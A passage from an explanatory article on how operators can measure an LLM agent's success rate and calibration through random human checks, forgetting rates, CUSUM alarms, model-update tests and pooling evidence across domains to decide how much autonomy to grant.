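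This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose some queries are for internal use, and a missed error in one loses only 20 minutes. Checking a query takes 10 minutes, so the threshold for accepting it unchecked is 50%. At the true rate of 66%, accepting a query unchecked loses 6.8 minutes on average. An operator who believed the 0.42 figure would check them all and waste an average of 3.2 minutes on each.

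Subtracting the gap from the stated confidence is fine, because 0.90 − 0.24 gives the success rate, 0.66. The operator can avoid the double count by using the success rate to decide how far to rely on the agent's work, and the gap to decide whether to believe what the agent says about that work.

### Choosing which tasks to check

These figures assume that the checked tasks are a fair sample, but reviewers prefer to check work the agent sounds unsure about. Out of 1,000 tasks, Agent B from the first section is confident about 600 (570 right) and hesitant about 400 (230 right). If the operator checks all the hesitant tasks and one in five of the confident ones, it finds 344 right out of 520, or 66%, while the true rate is 80%.

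The operator can correct for this by weighting each result by the inverse of its probability of being checked. Each of the 120 confident tasks in the sample stands for five, so the 114 right answers among them count as 570. Adding the 230 right answers from the other tasks gives 800 out of 1,000. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human checks with known probabilities as the default way to measure an agent's success rate. The estimate is unbiased however unreliable the agent's confidence is, provided the operator sets the probabilities before drawing the sample and picks tasks at random.

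When an operator can check only a few answers, the way the checks are divided between confidence levels affects how far off the accuracy estimate is. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated checking 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to a set of exam questions, 80.5% of which it had answered correctly. When they spread the checks equally over the confidence levels, the estimate was typically off by 4.56 points, because many checks went to levels the model rarely used. When they matched the checks to the number of answers at each level, it was off by 2.46 points. A plain random sample would be off by about 2.8 points, so an operator who doesn't want the extra bookkeeping loses little accuracy by using one.

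A language model could do the checking more cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right queries and 40% of wrong ones. In Domain B it would accept 76% of them. The operator can work back to the true rate:

$$\frac{0.763 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} = 0.66.$$

To do so, the operator has to know the 95% and the 40%, and measuring them also takes human checks. In tests by Choi and colleagues, using a judge reduced human checks for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting for its errors would have taken about four times as many human checks as measuring GPT-5.5 directly. When most answers are right, a judge can look accurate just by accepting nearly everything.

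### Choosing a half-life

A domain that gets 20 random checks a month soon has results from several seasons, and the operator has to decide how quickly the old ones should lose weight. The decision amounts to a trade between noise and delay. If each result has a weight $w_i$, the sample is as informative about a constant success rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

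equally weighted results. Afrin and Shihab use this formula to diagnose uneven weights. For $m$ checks a month whose weight shrinks by a factor $w$ each month, it settles at $m(1+w)/(1-w)$ in the long run. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, derive the same limit for forecasts of irregular demand, such as sales of spare parts. A half-life of $h$ months means $w = 2^{-1/h}$.

The figures in the table are for a success rate near 80%. If the rate suddenly dropped from 80% to 60%, the estimate would take the time shown in the last column to come within 5 percentage points of the new rate.

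| Half-life | Effective checks | Standard error | Smallest gap that stands out | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0.052 | 0.10 | 2 months |
| 3 months | 174 | 0.030 | 0.06 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 693 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 24 months |

A one-month half-life lets the trust score follow changes quickly but is too short to confirm an overconfidence of 5 points. A twelve-month half-life is long enough, but the score would take two years to catch up with the drop. The forgetting factors in the earlier ledgers give half-lives far shorter than either. With a factor of 0.9 per result, a result loses half its weight after 6.6 more results, or about ten days at 20 checks a month.

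The advantage of a long half-life also builds slowly. After one year the agent has had only 240 checks, which are worth 231 with a twelve-month half-life. It would take more than four years to get within a tenth of 693, and few agents will run on the same model for that long. If the operator changes models every six months and restarts the record each time, the record ends up worth 119 checks with a twelve-month half-life, 104 with three months and 58 with one. Three months is therefore a reasonable choice for this agent, since the score loses very little precision and corrects itself faster.

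These effective numbers don't account for idle time. If the agent does nothing for six months, all its results lose weight equally, and the formula gives the same answer as before. The operator should use the total weight instead, as a Beta ledger does, to account for the chance that things have changed. If Domain A's 200 results are all recent and the agent then sits idle for six months, a three-month half-life leaves a total weight of 50. The estimate stays at 0.88, but the lower end of its interval falls from 0.83 to 0.76. That is below the threshold, so a person checks the agent's first bug fixes when it returns.

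### Watching for a sudden or gradual decline

A separate alarm can detect sudden drops, so the half-life doesn't have to be short. The standard method is CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses it to decide when to retire an agent's stored memories. CUSUM keeps a running total. In a simple version for this agent, each failure adds 2 points, each success subtracts 1, the total never goes below 0, and the alarm goes off at 10. As long as the agent succeeds 80% of the time, false alarms occur about once every 660 checks, or every 33 months. If its success rate falls to 60%, the alarm goes off after about 32 checks on average, or seven weeks.

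*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for this kind of monitoring for deployed models in general. An alarm could lead to recalibration, human review or the suspension of one feature, and Xie notes that old calibration guarantees may have to be rebuilt after a break.

The alarm has to be based on checked outcomes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for signs of falling accuracy that an operator could see without knowing the right answers, but none of its detection tests succeeded. Two automatic measures of reply quality rose while accuracy fell, because a failing model's replies became more alike and stayed coherent.

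Gradual decline is harder to catch. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a monitor with a fixed baseline raises alarms about agents that are legitimately learning, while one with an adaptive baseline can miss an agent that turns bad slowly enough. For example, if an agent gets one point worse every month, its one-month average stays only about 3 points below its three-month average, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but after a year the agent has lost 12 points. A fixed baseline is better for a trust score. The operator can keep the success rate from the agent's first months and compare new results with it, and an alarm about an agent that has improved only requires a look at the log.

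If the decline is only in Domain B, only Domain B's record should fade faster. *PEARL* (2026) makes the same argument about learning a user's preferences. If only $s$ of $d$ directions have changed, forgetting everything adds $d/s$ times as much uncertainty as forgetting only what changed. By analogy, if one of an operator's six equally sized domains has changed, shortening every half-life would discard about six times as much evidence as necessary.

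### A model update in July

Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time for six months, then the provider replaces its model and the success rate falls to 60%. Three months later, after 60 new checks, the estimate would be 0.62 with a one-month half-life, 0.69 with three months and 0.72 with twelve. If the date of the change is known, resetting the estimate at that point works better than any half-life. A reset in July, when the model changed, would have given about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.06.

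The operator can often find this out before switching to the new version. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a set of fresh ones, and listing the requests on which the new version's decision differs, for example where it answers a request that the old version escalated. Such a change may be an improvement, so somebody has to inspect it.

To see whether the new version is worse, the operator should compare the two versions task by task. Say the old model solves 88 of 100 stored tasks and the new one solves 80. If these results are treated as two separate samples, the drop could easily be chance, with a one-sided probability of about 6%. But suppose the old model alone solved 9 of the tasks and the new model alone solved 1. If the versions were equally good, each of those 10 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and the new model would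 win at most 1 of them only 1.1% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends for detecting degraded models.

The operator can use results after the switch to decide how much of the old record to keep. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026), which is on a different subject, compares how well new counts fit the accumulated history with how well they fit a fresh start, here a uniform prior. For Domain A, the history is 176 right out of 200. If the new model gets 18 of its first 20 bug fixes right, that result is about 5 times as probable under the old record as under the uniform prior, and the operator can keep the record. If it gets 12 right, the result is about 21 times as probable under the uniform prior, and the operator should discard the old results. For results in between, the operator can keep a fraction of the record, as in the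 earlier partial reset.

The record of confidence may remain more useful after an update than one would expect. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separately trained confidence estimator worked about equally well on versions of a model from different stages of training, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.89. But these were versions of one model, and the estimator transferred less reliably when training had changed the model's internal workings more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored models that companies offer online and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, which is another reason to run the CUSUM alarm.

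### Borrowing evidence for a new domain

The agent now starts writing data-cleaning scripts (Domain C), and 6 of its first 10 are right. That is too little to go on, but the operator also knows that agents of this kind average 80% across domains. Bai and Chu use a standard formula from insurance to combine the two. The domain's own success rate gets a weight of

$$\frac{n}{n+\phi},$$

and the general average gets the rest. The number $\phi$ is small if domains differ a lot and large if they are much alike. If success rates typically differ between domains by 10 points, $\phi$ is 0.80 × 0.20/0.10² − 1, or 15. Domain C's own results then get a weight of 10/25, and the estimate is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.80, or 0.72. Domain B has 50 results and a weight of 0.77. Borrowing raises its estimate only from 0.66 to 0.69, which doesn't restore its autonomy.

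With two or three domains, the operator has to guess how much they differ. Bai and Chu show that an estimate of the difference from so few groups can easily come out as zero by chance, and that discounting old results makes this more likely. The formula then gives every domain the same average, whatever its own record, which would hide Domain B's failures again, so it is safer to assume that domains differ a lot.

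Borrowing a correction for confidence is riskier than borrowing a success rate, but pooling several domains helps. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, temperature scaling fitted to all the other domains together improved the Brier score almost as much as 16 local results did (by 0.163 against 0.171), though it did harm about twice as often. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a borrowed correction occasionally beats a local one, when the local errors are too small to learn from and the other domain's errors are in the same direction. Even a good correction has limits if the new domain is unlike the others. *Pinocchio* (2026) found that recalibration restored a confidence estimator's calibration in unseen domains, but not the ranking ability it had lost there.

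### Earning trust back

An agent that has lost autonomy in Domain B needs a way to show that it has improved. Barring it from writing queries would also stop new evidence from accumulating, as a fixed trust threshold did in the simulation by Chard and colleagues. Under this procedure, the agent keeps writing queries and a person checks all of them, so evidence accumulates faster than before. If the agent writes 60 queries a month and the operator used to check 20, the number of checked outcomes triples.

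Suppose someone fixes the cause of the errors by adding a description of the database to the agent's instructions. That is a known change, so the operator starts a new record for Domain B. If the agent gets 63 of the next 70 queries right, over about five weeks, the interval runs from 81% to 95%. Its lower end is above the threshold, so the operator can go back to checking a random sample. If the operator had kept the old results at full weight, the estimate would be 96 out of 120, exactly 80%, and the operator could not yet go back to random samples.

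If there is no known change, the old results should stay in the record and fade at their usual rate, because a short run of successes may just be luck. An agent that is still right only 66% of the time has a one in eight chance of getting five queries in a row right, but it would almost never get 63 out of 70 right.

The operator can avoid switching back and forth by removing autonomy only when the whole interval is below 80%, restoring it only when the whole interval is above 80%, and otherwise leaving the agent's autonomy unchanged. The operator should decide separately whether to trust the agent's stated confidence again. If the repaired agent is right 90% of the time but now says 99% about every query, its success rate is high enough to let its work through. The operator should still read each 99% as 90%, and should check every query for which a missed error would lose more than 100 minutes.
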